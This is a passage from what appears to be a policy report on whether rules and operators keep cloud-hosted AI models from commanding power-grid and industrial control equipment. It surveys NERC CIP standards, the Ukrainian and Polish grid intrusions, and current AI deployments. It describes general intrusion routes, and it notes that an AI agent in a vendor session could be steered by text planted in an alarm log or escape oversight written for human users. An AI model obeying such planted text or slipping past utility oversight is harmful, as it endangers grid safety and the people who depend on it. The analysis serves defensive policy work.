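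That last figure should be discounted somewhat, because it describes rated capacity, which the panels rarely reach all at once, and some of the inverters are probably not online. The council's members also compete with the two companies. But even if the inverters were running at a fifth of their rated output, switching off 9 percent of them would remove 3 gigawatts.

A manufacturer that did this deliberately would destroy its own export business, so there is good reason not to expect it in peacetime. That reason applies less to a manufacturer acting under a government's orders, or to an intruder in the manufacturer's cloud. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that US experts had found undocumented cellular radios in some Chinese inverters and batteries. China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called the smearing of Chinese infrastructure. No government has published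 a technical description of the radios, so it is hard to know what they could do.

### Lithuania, the EU and the United States

In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament passed a law that bars manufacturers from countries it considers a threat, chiefly China, from remotely accessing the management systems of solar, wind and storage plants larger than 100 kilowatts. The law took effect for new plants in May 2025 and gave existing ones another year to comply. Owners may keep their Chinese inverters if someone else handles the remote control. Household systems fall below the threshold, though their combined capacity is large.

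The European Commission has started by restricting EU funding for solar projects that use Chinese-made inverters. *Impacts of the EU inverter ban* (2026) attributes the restrictions to the perceived risk of cyberattacks and blackouts. SolarPower Europe complained in July that the rules were unclear and caused "deep uncertainty" (Norman, *SolarPower Europe*, 2026). The Commission refused to delay the phase-out (Euronews, *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters*, 2026), which has a deadline of November 1 (Euronews, *Frist 1. November*, 2026).

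A funding rule doesn't affect inverters already on roofs or projects that don't need EU money. The next measures may go further. *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) describes a draft that would target particular companies instead of countries of origin. *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026) reports that in October, advisers to the Commission recommended restricting such suppliers' components and software in every part of the market, including plug-in systems. Including software makes sense, because a European-made inverter that gets updates from a high-risk supplier's cloud would have the same write path.

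US measures are also mainly financial. The tax law of July 2025 denies clean-energy credits to many projects that begin construction after 2025 if too much of their equipment comes from companies with ties to China and certain other countries. Starting in October 2027, an earlier law bars the Defense Department from buying batteries made by six Chinese companies, including CATL. The utility Duke Energy had already disconnected CATL batteries at the Marine Corps base Camp Lejeune. CATL called the security accusations false and said the products it sold to the United States had no communication interface that would let it control them. If they have no such interface, any path for remote commands would run through the batteries' inverters and control software, which often come from other companies.

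### Ukraine in 2015 and Poland in 2025

The intruders behind the Ukrainian blackout of December 2015 also used remote access, but it was the electricity companies' own, not a vendor's. Months earlier they had emailed infected documents to office staff and begun collecting passwords. They then logged in over the companies' virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted connections for remote staff, which did not require a second proof of identity. They opened breakers with the ordinary control software, so they did not need to find a flaw in the breakers themselves. Some operators watched the cursor move across their screens as this happened. The intruders also disabled communications devices at substations, which is one reason crews had to close the breakers by hand.

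Ten years later, attackers exploited the same weakness at many sites in Poland at once. On December 29, 2025, in freezing weather, they struck at least 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national response team, traces the farm attacks to gateways that provided remote service access to unmanned substations. The gateways were open to the internet and required only a password. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen account may have given access to several.

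Many of the farms had divided their networks, but the attackers had administrator rights on the device that enforced the divisions, and much of the equipment behind it still had its factory passwords. The attackers damaged the controllers that link the farms to the grid operators. The operators could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers could have disrupted generation as well, though losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time.

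At the large heating plant, the attackers again used accounts that needed only a password. The plant had a jump host, the intermediary that a brokered connection requires, but the gateway stored the jump host login for some of these accounts. Anyone who got into one of those accounts could therefore reach the jump host without a second check. The attackers eventually tried to erase the plant's computers, but its security software stopped them.

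A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the attackers reached it from a wind farm. They moved from the farm's gateway to its cellular router, and from there onto a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with substations. Any device on that network could contact any other. One of those devices was a controller at the heating plant that still had its factory password, and the attackers went through it into the plant's control network.

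The intruders explored for about a week, then stopped several controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. Plant staff first blamed a contractor, whose engineers were doing maintenance that day. When outside engineers regularly change settings, staff can easily mistake an intruder's changes for the engineers' work.

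The grid operator had required commands to travel over a separate serial link but set no rules for the router's management page, which the attackers used. CERT Polska advises owners to stop devices on private mobile networks from contacting one another, and to treat any network they cannot inspect as no more trustworthy than the internet. It found the risky configuration common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere.

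Nobody had to be near any of these sites to connect, and software running in a data center could have logged in with the same passwords. The attackers had direct command of the smaller plant's controllers for nearly five hours through equipment that other companies had installed for legitimate reasons.

### What NERC requires

North American grid standards regulate vendor access more strictly at sites whose loss could do more damage to the bulk power system (large power plants and high-voltage transmission). The largest control centers count as high impact. Many other control centers, major substations and the shared controls of power plants of 1,500 megawatts or more count as medium impact, and the remaining sites count as low impact.

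| Sites | Standard and date in force | Requirements for vendor access |
|---|---|---|
| High impact, and medium impact with outside network connections | CIP-005-7, October 2022; its first vendor rules date from October 2020 | Route people's remote sessions through an intermediate system, with encryption and multifactor authentication. Be able to identify active vendor connections and cut them off |
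| Low impact | CIP-003-9, April 2026 | Where vendors have remote access, be able to identify it, disable it and detect malicious traffic on it |
| Rooftop solar and most local distribution | None | None |

The intermediate system required at large sites does the same job as a broker. Small, low-impact sites may still let a vendor connect without one, and their vendor rules do not require a second proof of identity. A wind farm like those in Poland would probably be a low-impact site, if it were large enough for the rules to cover it. NERC has written a stricter version of the rules for these sites, CIP-003-11, which adds authentication of remote users.

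Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* lists the vendor requirements for large and small sites among the oversight priorities for 2027. The rule on the network perimeter at large sites is also included and is new to the list. The plan guides the regional bodies that audit utilities, but an audit won't necessarily cover every item.

The rules let a vendor send commands. They ensure that the utility can identify and end the vendor's connection, but this helps only if someone notices a problem in time.

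### An AI agent in the engineer's chair

The pump manufacturer could replace its support engineer with an AI agent, a model that uses software on its own to carry out tasks. The agent would use her account to open the same session through the same broker. If it runs in a data center, a cloud-hosted model would then have direct command of pump 2, with the manufacturer's authorization. The waterworks may not know, because its contract names only the manufacturer and the broker checks only the account.

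NERC's current rules on interactive remote access assume a human user. Its glossary defines the term as access initiated by a person and excludes communication between systems. If an auditor counted an AI agent's session as communication between systems, the requirements for an intermediate system and multifactor authentication might not apply to it. The duty to identify and cut off vendor connections would still apply, because it covers both interactive access and communication between systems.

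Live supervision would also be harder. A utility employee can follow an engineer who clicks through menus, but an agent can make dozens of changes in a minute. The manufacturer could also run the agent at hundreds of customers' sites at once, so a mistake in its instructions could affect every pump of the same model, whereas an engineer's mistake usually affects one. The agent might also treat text in an alarm log as an instruction, which would let someone steer it without stealing its password. However, an agent can follow a checklist and record everything it does every time, which a tired engineer working at 3 a.m. may not do.

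There appears to be no public account of a vendor letting a general-purpose AI agent open support sessions or command customers' control equipment unsupervised, but conventional software already does something similar. Deye says its authorization check worked without human involvement, and virtual power plants, which coordinate thousands of home batteries as a single power station, send commands automatically. A manufacturer with such a system could have an AI model choose the commands, and customers' devices would receive them the same way as before.

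An owner could try to prevent this by requiring vendors to disclose any use of agents, approving each session live, and setting limits in a controller that the vendor cannot edit. Few owners are ready to do this. Muncaster reports that only a fifth of organizations in the 2026 SANS survey have a fully functional program for managing risks from suppliers. A third are deploying AI or automation tools of their own to cover staff shortages, and vendors have the same incentive.

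### How much rules and people hold back

The third premise does not hold for equipment that takes commands from a manufacturer's cloud, as some inverters do. These inverters may have no operator who approves commands, and no NERC rule covers those on roofs. Lithuania's law restricts foreign manufacturers' access to larger plants, but the restriction depends on where the manufacturer is based, so a domestic company could still let an AI model send the commands.

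The assumption that control systems are separated from internet-hosted AI is more accurate at large grid sites in North America, where a vendor's engineer must connect through an intermediate system and the utility must be able to end the connection. Even there, the rules cover the connection more than the commands sent over it. Few organizations in the SANS survey have fully implemented live approval. If AI agents are still rare at the vendor's end, it is mainly because vendors have not chosen to use them, and a vendor could start without changing the network.

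"Nearly all" is much easier to defend as a description of current practice than as a claim about what the safeguards would stop, since most vendor commands probably still come from people or conventional software. The strictest safeguards protect the bulk power system, where the industry is now arguing over whether the control systems themselves should be allowed to move to the cloud.

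## Whether grid control systems may run in the cloud

Vendors usually connect from outside to a control system on the owner's premises. A utility could also move the control system itself into a cloud provider's data center. The control server, the database of readings and the software behind the operators' screens would then run on rented computers, and every command to open a breaker would travel from there over a network to the substation. This would create a permanent write path from the cloud to the utility's equipment. An AI model in the same data center would not automatically have access to that path, but only software permissions would keep it from using it.

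In North America, the NERC CIP standards determine whether a utility may run grid control systems in the cloud, based on the size of the site and how the utility plans to use the cloud.

### What the standards cover

The standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves, apply to the bulk electric system. FERC describes this system as generally the transmission equipment that operates at 100 kilovolts or more and the power plants connected at that voltage. The system does not include the local distribution lines that serve homes and most businesses.

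In the bulk system, the strictest requirements protect "BES cyber systems", computers whose loss or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. These include a server that opens breakers but not a billing server. The rules for cloud use depend on the same impact levels as the rules for vendor access. A control center that balances at least 3,000 megawatts of generation is high impact, and one that runs power plants totaling at least 1,500 megawatts in a single interconnected grid is medium impact. Most sites are low impact.

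### Four uses of the cloud

| Use of the cloud | Low impact | Medium and high impact |
|---|---|---|
| Storing sensitive grid data | Allowed, with no specific data rules | Allowed since January 2024 if the utility controls who can read the data |
| Security monitoring and access control | Allowed | No explicit ban, but very hard to certify |
| Analysis | Allowed | Allowed if the grid can do without the results for 15 minutes; the data rules still apply |
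| Running the control system | Allowed, and some operators do it | No explicit ban, but nearly impossible to certify |

Sensitive grid data means information that would help an intruder, such as network diagrams, firewall rules and lists of who has access. Until 2024, the standards regulated access to the places where a utility stored this data, and no utility could show an auditor that it controlled a storage location inside someone else's data center. *BCSI in the Cloud* (Faulhefer, 2026) explains that the revised standards, CIP-004-7 and CIP-011-3, instead regulate who can obtain and use the data. If a utility encrypts its diagrams and keeps the keys, the cloud provider cannot read them, and the utility does not have to account for the provider's staff.

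That works for storage but not for software that has to read the data. A cloud-based work-management system cannot schedule repairs from an encrypted file. NERC's *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Meeting* (2024) records that the team drafting the new cloud rules noted this gap. An AI model that reviews firewall rules has the same problem. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* lists access by AI tools among the issues FERC's auditors raised this year. Tom Alrich, a consultant who blogs about the standards, writes in Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* that most utilities have been reluctant even to try, because they lack solid guidance on the documentation a software provider would have to produce.

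Security software is a harder case because programs that control logins to a large control center, or watch its network for intruders, have to meet many of the same requirements as the control system. Utilities with low-impact sites can buy these tools as a cloud service, but the largest utilities mostly have to run them on their own hardware.

Whether analysis software may run in the cloud depends on the 15-minute test. A forecast of next week's demand can run anywhere, since the grid is unaffected if it arrives an hour late. But operators may act within minutes on a program that warns which line will overload if another one trips. If they depend on that program, the utility has to treat it much like the control server.

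Some smaller, low-impact companies already control their generators from cloud-based control centers, and these companies are growing past 1,500 megawatts, according to the presentation *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Update* (Folkerth, 2026). Lew Folkerth is a member of the drafting team and works for ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that audit utilities. For example, a wind and solar operator with 1,450 megawatts can run everything on rented servers. If it buys a 60-megawatt solar farm, its control center becomes medium impact, and it has to meet requirements that its cloud provider cannot help it satisfy.

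### Why nobody can certify it

No CIP standard explicitly bans the cloud. The obstacle is that the standards define a cyber asset as a programmable electronic device, and their other definitions build on this one. A utility must identify its devices, put them behind a guarded network boundary and a locked door, record their configuration, check for new security patches at least every 35 days, and run background checks on people with access to them.

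A utility with 40 servers in its own building can track patches, visitors and background checks with a spreadsheet and a badge reader. In a cloud data center, the control software might move from one physical machine to another within minutes, and some services run a customer's code without the customer choosing a machine. To comply, the utility would need patch records and visitor logs for every server that might have run its software, and background checks for every technician who might have worked on one. The provider may well patch faster and have better physical security than the utility, but it does not keep records in this form for each customer.

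The network boundary causes a similar problem. Cloud services rely mainly on checking who is making a request, which is why Folkerth's slides repeat the saying "identity is the new perimeter". An auditor of a large utility's cloud service will not find the kind of perimeter the standards describe.

Alrich writes in *Waist deep in the Big Muddy* that larger utilities cannot run grid control systems in the cloud without risking violations of many requirements, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. In June 2024, Puesh Kumar, who then led the Energy Department's cybersecurity office, said that regulations often prohibit large fossil-fuel plants from using the cloud (Federal News Network, *Energy working with renewables industry, cloud providers on cyber requirements*). The rules do not explicitly prohibit it, but they have that effect.

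### From the 2024 data rules to Project 2023-09

The standards are older than most cloud services. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, traces them to a voluntary 2003 standard and a set of standards that NERC filed with FERC in August 2006. In a February 2020 notice, FERC asked the industry about cloud computing. It cited an earlier statement by the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, that the vast majority of new products from many of its vendors were cloud-based.

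The data rules of January 2024 were the first concession. In July 2023, representatives of ISO New England, which runs the grid in six northeastern states, and of the wind and solar developer EDF Renewables had already asked NERC to allow cloud services for every kind of regulated system. Their request became Project 2023-09. The revised version, NERC's *Standard Authorization Request* (2024), says the new requirements should "enable but not require" cloud use and should affect the existing standards as little as possible. NERC's *Comment Report* (2024) counts 40 sets of responses to the original request, from about 85 companies.

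The drafting team spent the first eight months of 2025 trying to fit cloud use into the existing standards, with one new standard, CIP-016, to cover the rest. Folkerth says this needed too many changes and that CIP-016 would have been huge. At its first in-person meeting, in August, the team decided to write a separate series of standards instead.

It described the new series in a white paper on December 18, 2025, and took comments until February 2, 2026. The 45 sets of responses were mostly positive, according to Folkerth. In January 2026, NERC's roadmap for the CIP standards recommended making the project a high priority, and the team began meeting in person every month. Drafts of four standards were released on July 8, 2026, and were open for informal comment until August 21.

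Under Folkerth's March schedule, the team would ask in September for permission to hold a first ballot. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), a training company's guide, said formal comments and a ballot were still expected later in the year. There is no sign of a result so far, and Faulhefer was still calling the series "proposed" on November 25. According to Morgan Lewis, the goal is to finish the project by the end of 2027. Industry voters, NERC's board and FERC must all approve the standards, and utilities then get time to prepare.

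An earlier project suggests that this will take longer. Project 2016-02, which began in 2016 judging by its number, set out to adapt the standards to virtual machines, software computers that can share one physical machine. The 11 revised standards take effect on July 1, 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), although utilities may adopt them early. They should make it easier for a utility to run virtual machines on hardware it controls, but they do not solve the problem of hardware owned by a cloud provider.

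### How the CIP-100 series would work

The new standards would run parallel to the old ones, with matching numbers. CIP-102 corresponds to CIP-002, which sorts systems by impact. CIP-103 corresponds to CIP-003, which covers governance, and CIP-113 corresponds to CIP-013, which covers suppliers. CIP-105 combines the existing rules on network perimeters and system security. Later drafts are supposed to cover staff, incident response, recovery and problems specific to the cloud.

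A utility would choose one series of standards for each system. It could keep its energy management system, the control software for the whole grid, on site under the old series and put a cloud-hosted historian under the new one. Any system with a cloud component would have to follow the new series. A utility that wanted only one set of paperwork could also use the new series for its on-site equipment.

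The draft would define what needs protection by function instead of by device. It covers any service or system whose loss, degradation or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes, wherever it runs and whoever owns the hardware. Redundancy does not count, so a utility could not exempt a control service by keeping a spare copy in another city. The draft uses the zones and conduits from IEC 62443 to define network boundaries.

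The CIP-100 requirements would state objectives, whereas the current standards prescribe specific actions, such as reviewing patches every 35 days. A CIP-100 requirement might require only that the utility authorize, control and monitor access. The utility would then explain how it does so in a system security plan.

For a cloud-based control center, the plan might specify that operators log in with a physical security key, that the provider's staff cannot open the control software, and that the utility conducts a weekly review of a log of every administrator's actions. It would also list which of these tasks the provider is responsible for. A senior manager would have to approve the plan at least every 15 months, and auditors would check whether the utility had followed it.

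This makes it possible to certify cloud control, but it also makes compliance harder to judge. An auditor can easily tell whether 35 days have passed, but may disagree with a utility about whether a plan achieves its objective. Morgan Lewis expects uncertainty over how to interpret the requirements, and more paperwork at companies that have to run both compliance systems. Commenters on the white paper asked for field trials before final approval, guidance on writing the plans, and a schedule for retiring the old series so that the two do not run in parallel indefinitely.

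### The Energy Department's profile

On December 1, 2026, the US Department of Energy published a guide for energy companies considering cloud services for operational technology. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) describes the 244-page guide. For each category of a widely used NIST framework, the guide lists the risks of using the cloud and the controls that could reduce them. It separates the customer's controls from the provider's, and has 56 lists of provider controls. Utilities including Duke Energy and Southern Company worked on it with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google.

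The profile covers both companies that run their own control software on rented servers and companies that buy a finished service from a vendor, which may itself rent servers. It calls for a formal decision on whether to go ahead, and treats changing nothing as a possible right answer.

The document is voluntary, and its disclaimer says it is not intended for regulatory use. Following all 244 pages would give a large utility a much better idea of its risks, but would not bring it closer to passing a CIP audit. The provider lists may still be useful for CIP-100 because they give utilities something concrete to put in a contract.

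### The case for the cloud

Supporters point first to computing power. Grid operators now receive data from phasor measurement units, sensors that typically report 30 or 60 times a second, and have to simulate a system with far more wind and solar power than before. NERC's authorization request says that these tasks require unprecedented data storage, and that cloud services can supply both storage and computing as needed.

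They also argue that the rules keep good security tools out of the control centers that most need them. According to Folkerth, on-site software for detecting intruders is becoming less capable and more expensive than the cloud versions. ReliabilityFirst's *The emerging risk of NOT using cloud services* treats avoiding the cloud as itself a danger. In a December 2025 post on Energy Central, Alrich goes further, saying the rules have already harmed the security of the North American grid.

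Some vendors leave utilities little choice but to use the cloud, because they have stopped selling software that runs on site or are making it clearly inferior to the cloud version. According to the drafting team's 2024 notes, this mostly affects ancillary products such as ticketing and work management, though Folkerth's more recent slides also list network monitoring.

Finally, a cloud provider can keep copies of a system running in several regions, so a fire or flood at one site does not stop it. A small wind company with one server room could hardly afford this on its own.

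These are good arguments, but they support moving different systems to the cloud. Simulations need enormous computing power, but a server that polls substations and relays commands does not. Better intruder detection is a reason to allow cloud-based security tools. NERC could have allowed those first, since its authorization request permitted addressing one type of system at a time. The argument about vendors so far applies mainly to software around the control system. Only the spare capacity clearly benefits control itself, and large grid operators must already maintain backup control centers.

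The strongest argument for allowing control in the cloud is the situation of companies that already do it. An operator that has run its wind farms from rented servers for years would have to build a server room because it bought one more solar farm. NERC's request mentions this problem, and EDF Renewables, one of the two companies behind the request, has an obvious interest in solving it. The forced move seems unlikely to make the grid safer if the operator has never run its own servers.

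### The case against

If a control center runs in the cloud and its link to the cloud fails, the operators' screens go blank, although power plants hold their last set points and the grid does not collapse at once. A utility with its own control center also relies on communications, but it can use its own fiber and radio to reach its substations.

Cloud-based control systems' dependence on telephone companies' networks is most serious after a blackout. To restart a dead grid, operators start a few plants that need no outside power and use them to bring up the rest, section by section. They need working control systems throughout. If those systems are in a distant data center, the telephone companies' equipment that connects them to the grid must have power too. When Spain and Portugal lost electricity on April 28, 2025, mobile networks failed over the following hours as their backup batteries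 ran down. NERC lists this kind of restart among the risks that the drafting team must consider.

Cloud control also conflicts with the CI Fortify advice to prepare for weeks or months of isolation. A utility whose control server is in the cloud would lose central control when it disconnected, unless it kept a second system on site and staff who practiced using it.

Opponents also worry that one cloud failure could disrupt many companies at once. On October 20, 2025, a fault in an automated system that manages network addresses made a central AWS database service unreachable in northern Virginia. The effects spread to other services, lasted about 15 hours, and disrupted payments, messaging and video doorbells. Some AWS functions elsewhere also had problems because they depended on Virginia. Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of any one large plant or line, but not normally for ten neighboring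 utilities losing their control screens in the same minute, which could happen if all ten used the same region of one provider. The Atlantic Council's *Critical infrastructure and the cloud* (2023) argued that policymakers have to change how they handle risk as dependence on the cloud grows.

Copies in several regions would have helped many customers that day, but they don't protect against every mistake. In May 2024, a configuration error by Google deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, in both locations where the fund kept copies. UniSuper recovered after more than a week of disruption, partly because it had kept backups with a different provider.

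Jurisdiction matters because NERC's standards also apply in much of Canada, and Hydro-Québec has a seat on the drafting team. A Canadian utility that uses an American cloud provider exposes part of its grid to US courts and sanctions. A 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data that a US company holds abroad. The utility can protect stored files from such demands by encrypting them with its own keys, but encryption can't keep a service running if a government orders the provider to cut it off.

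The last objection is that a utility may need the provider's records to show an auditor that nobody tampered with its control server. Large providers publish certificates and auditors' reports that cover their service as a whole, but they are reluctant to open their data centers to auditors from thousands of customers. Morgan Lewis expects compliance to depend heavily on what a contract obliges the provider to record, disclose and support. A small utility will have little power to negotiate such terms with Amazon or Microsoft.

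A fair comparison would set these risks against those of utilities' current control rooms, many of which have poorly divided networks and outdated equipment. A provider's data center is probably harder to break into than the average utility's server room. But a break-in or failure there could affect many utilities at once, and a grid can cope with frequent small losses more easily than with one very large one. This is a reason to limit how much generation any one cloud region may control. Neither the current standards nor the published outlines of the new ones appear to set such a limit.

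### Alrich's criticism of the drafting

Alrich wants cloud control to be legal but has been among the harshest critics of the effort to legalize it. In *NERC CIP*, a July 2025 post on Energy Central, he objected that the team was discussing requirements before it had settled what evidence a cloud provider could supply. If providers will not produce a certain record, a new standard that requires it repeats the old problem.

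By November 2025 he thought the team was on the wrong track and unlikely ever to finish its tasks, as he wrote in Energy Central's *What I am proposing for cloud “regulation”*. In January he listened to a webinar on the white paper and took the title of his next post from Pete Seeger's song about a captain who keeps ordering his men deeper into a river.

The team has since done better than he predicted, with four draft standards in July. His point about evidence still looks right. Objective-based requirements give a utility more freedom in choosing its evidence, and the team must consider third-party certificates under the authorization request, but someone still has to decide whether a general certificate is enough for a control center that serves millions of people. If auditors reject the certificate, the utility will again need records that the provider does not hand out.

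### Small generators, distribution and virtual power plants

A growing share of the power system is outside the rules that keep large utilities waiting to use the cloud. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, told the American Public Power Association that low-impact systems, third-party operators and newly registered solar, wind and battery plants play "a critical role in grid operations" but fall outside the medium- and high-impact standards. Georgoulis's *CIP Roadmap* reports the same finding from NERC's January 2026 roadmap. The new registrants are plants of at least 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 megawatts) connected at 60 kilovolts or more, which were previously too small to require registration.

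FERC's auditors have noticed that small plants can be significant when controlled together. Ampyx Cyber's account of the 2026 audits describes affiliates and vendors controlling many generators together, and shared control centers that their owners had rated low impact. In the previous year's audits, FERC's staff advised utilities to count small local resources when rating a control center and to weigh the compliance risk of cloud services, according to the Troutman Energy Report. Auditors will look more closely at aggregated control in 2027, when NERC's oversight plan will treat it as a security risk, according to Ampyx Cyber.

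In March, FERC (2026) published its final rule on CIP-003-11, which tightens the rules for low-impact sites. The standard deals with remote access and does not prevent an operator from running its control system in the cloud.

Distribution networks have even fewer obligations. The Department of Energy has helped write cybersecurity baselines for distribution and for the small generators and batteries connected to it. States decide whether and how to apply these baselines.

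Virtual power plants operate mostly in this gap. A company's software, typically in the cloud, monitors electricity prices and requests from the grid operator, and controls when thousands of home batteries, thermostats or car chargers use or supply power. The battery owner signs up once and does not approve each command. *Enhancing Cloud Cybersecurity Prescriptive Controls for Operation*, from the Idaho National Laboratory, lists virtual power plants among the utility industry's uses of the cloud.

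Virtual power plants are no longer small. On the evening of July 29, 2025, more than 100,000 home batteries in California supplied an average of 535 megawatts for two hours in a planned test, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the capacity of North American virtual power plants that year at 37.5 gigawatts, 25 times the 1,500-megawatt threshold at which a control center for ordinary power plants becomes medium impact. This comparison exaggerates the danger, because the total is divided among many companies and includes older programs that ask large customers to cut their use. Still, one company could assemble 1,500 megawatts of home batteries without becoming a generator operator as NERC defines the term.

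Someone who took over such a system could charge every battery when demand is highest. Like the inverter manufacturers' clouds, the system controls equipment in many homes from a single point.

### British advice and Chinese rules

Britain has no device-based rule keeping grid control systems out of the cloud. In its March 2024 guidance on cloud-hosted SCADA, NCSC leaves the decision to owners and asks them to base it on a risk assessment. An owner might move the whole system, or keep the main one on site and use the cloud only as a standby or for recovery. NCSC tells owners to check first whether they have staff who understand both cloud services and control systems, and whether their software suits the cloud. Old software copied to cloud servers without changes gains few of the cloud's security benefits and becomes easier to reach from the internet.

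This resembles CIP-100, which also requires the owner to justify its choices instead of working through a list. The standby option deserves more attention in North America than it gets. A cloud copy that operators activate only after losing their own control center would provide the spare capacity supporters want. If its connection to the equipment was actually off the rest of the time, intruders would have no permanent route through it.

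China takes the opposite position. Its revised rules for power monitoring systems, in effect since January 2025, require grid companies and power plants to separate the zone that controls equipment from the zone that manages information. Only a state-approved one-way isolation device may connect the two, and control traffic must use a dedicated network. Under these rules, a Chinese grid company could not run its real-time control system on a public cloud. It may build a private cloud in its own data centers, but an AI model there would be on-site, and the isolation argument does not cover on-site models.

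A drawback of the Chinese rule is that outside specialists and services can do less for the control system. But the rule is an example of what a regulator writes when it wants to keep commands from the internet away from the grid. It specifies the direction in which data may move, while NERC's standards specify how to look after a device.

### Premise 3 and the largest control centers

NERC's current standards offer the best support so far for the third premise, that rules or people keep AI from sending commands. If a cloud-hosted model could send set points straight to several large power plants, its misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes, so it would meet NERC's definition of a BES cyber system. The utility would then have to keep patch records for the servers that run the model and keep those servers behind locked doors, which it could not do. This makes it very difficult to authorize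 a cloud model to control the grid directly at medium- and high-impact sites.

The barrier is largely accidental. The definition was written with computers in a utility's own building in mind, and the standards don't address whether a remote AI model should command a generator. They also leave gaps. They allow a model to advise operators, who can follow its advice without checking it, and an AI agent in a vendor's remote session might count as a visitor's computer rather than part of the control system.

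CIP-100 would replace the accidental barrier with a deliberate test. A cloud-hosted model with this much influence would fall under the new definition, and the utility would have to explain in its security plan how it limits what the model can do. That could be a better safeguard than the present one if the plans are good and the auditors know what to look for. But the rules would permit some AI control, so the premise of network separation would no longer hold for the control centers where it is now strongest. On the present schedule, this is unlikely before 2028.

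The standards already allow an operator to run less than 1,500 megawatts of wind generation from the cloud, and they do not require a person to approve each command. They do not cover most virtual power plants. The dispatch software for these plants is mostly conventional today, and a company that replaced it with an AI model would not need a new network path or permission from NERC.

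## How AI models are connected to plants today

Owners' design choices partly determine whether rules and people keep AI from sending commands. Nobody has counted the AI models connected to industrial equipment, so the evidence comes mostly from companies' descriptions of their own systems. Krans and Idzikowski, who both work for a company that builds industrial control systems, write in *Agentic AI in OT* (2026) that most industrial deployments of AI agents are still in the earliest phase, in which the software monitors conditions and flags problems for a person to review.

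| Arrangement | Where the model runs | What comes back to the plant | Grade of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of exported data | A provider's data center | Nothing directly; staff read the results | Receiving data, sometimes advising |
| Assistant for operators or programmers | Usually a data center | Recommendations, or controller code that an engineer loads | Advising |
| Remote optimization | A data center | New settings, which on-site software checks | Changing settings within limits |
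| Language model connected to SCADA | Usually a data center | Whatever the connecting software permits | Up to direct command |
| On-site model | The owner's hardware | Depends on the plant's internal network | Any |

### Models that work on exported data

In January 2026 MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, announced a project with Microsoft. The American Public Power Association reports that MISO will build a shared data platform on Microsoft's cloud, where machine learning will help predict grid conditions and speed up decisions. Grid data goes to the cloud, and forecasts come back to MISO's staff. There is no public evidence that Microsoft's cloud can write data or commands to a power plant or to MISO's dispatch system.

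PJM's project with Google is even further from the equipment. According to Power Technology, Google and Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company, are developing AI tools to help PJM plan how new power plants connect to the grid. A mistake in a connection study could delay a solar farm, but it could not open a breaker. Reuters' *Microsoft works with major US electric grid operator* (2026) treats both projects as part of the technology industry's effort to secure electricity for its data centers.

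Data centers use similar tools. Phaidra, which sells AI software to data center operators, offers an assistant called Prism that combines equipment readings with site documents and reports its findings to staff. Phaidra's *Security for mission-critical infrastructure* states that Prism has no write paths into customers' control systems. Phaidra connects to customers over an encrypted link that opens from the customer's side, but such a link can still carry replies back to the customer. Prism's read-only status therefore depends on Phaidra's software design, which is a weaker guarantee than a data diode.

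### Assistants that advise grid staff

California's CAISO has the best-documented AI system in daily use at a US grid operator. It also coordinates reliability for much of the West, which includes checking whether planned outages of power plants and lines would endanger the grid. It receives more than 500 generator outage requests and 200 transmission outage requests every day.

The software vendor OATI announced a pilot of its generative AI platform at California ISO in July 2025, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (2026), by OATI senior vice president Khuhro, reports that the system is now in production.

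Each night, AI agents review the next day's 500 or more outage requests in under eight minutes. They compare each request with past outages, check its effects on the grid model and the market, and flag anything unusual. A separate agent answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and another monitors critical outages as conditions change.

OATI runs the software only in its own data centers. The software takes in outage requests and operating data and sends reports to CAISO's reviewers, who see the evidence behind each of the agents' recommendations and make the decision. But reviewing each day of outages takes about 40 hours of staff time, so the reviewers have a strong reason to rely on the reports. If an agent overlooked a conflict between two outages, a busy reviewer might overlook it too.

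Khuhro also describes research at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which AI agents run conventional power-flow software, which calculates how electricity would move through the grid. An agent can use the software to test its recommendation before an operator sees it. The agents in this research do not control breakers.

### Controller code that an engineer loads

Language models can also write the programs that run in controllers. According to ABI Research, CODESYS, which makes software for programming controllers, now lets customers choose which language model to use with that software. ABI Research names Siemens, Emerson and Schneider Electric as the leaders in this market.

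Suppose an engineer at the waterworks asks a cloud-hosted model for a routine that alternates between pumps 1 and 2 so that they wear evenly. She sends the request, probably with part of the existing program, and receives 150 lines of code on her workstation. One line restarts a pump two seconds after it stops, which could burn out the motor. The firewall wouldn't block that line, because she loads the program the same way she loads her own. The only checks are her review, a test on a simulator and any independent protection on the motor.

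Code written by a model still counts as advice under the five grades, because a person decides whether to load it. But the code may run for years after the model is no longer in use, and it can make changes that a recommended pump speed cannot, such as removing the limit on pump speeds.

### Google's data center cooling

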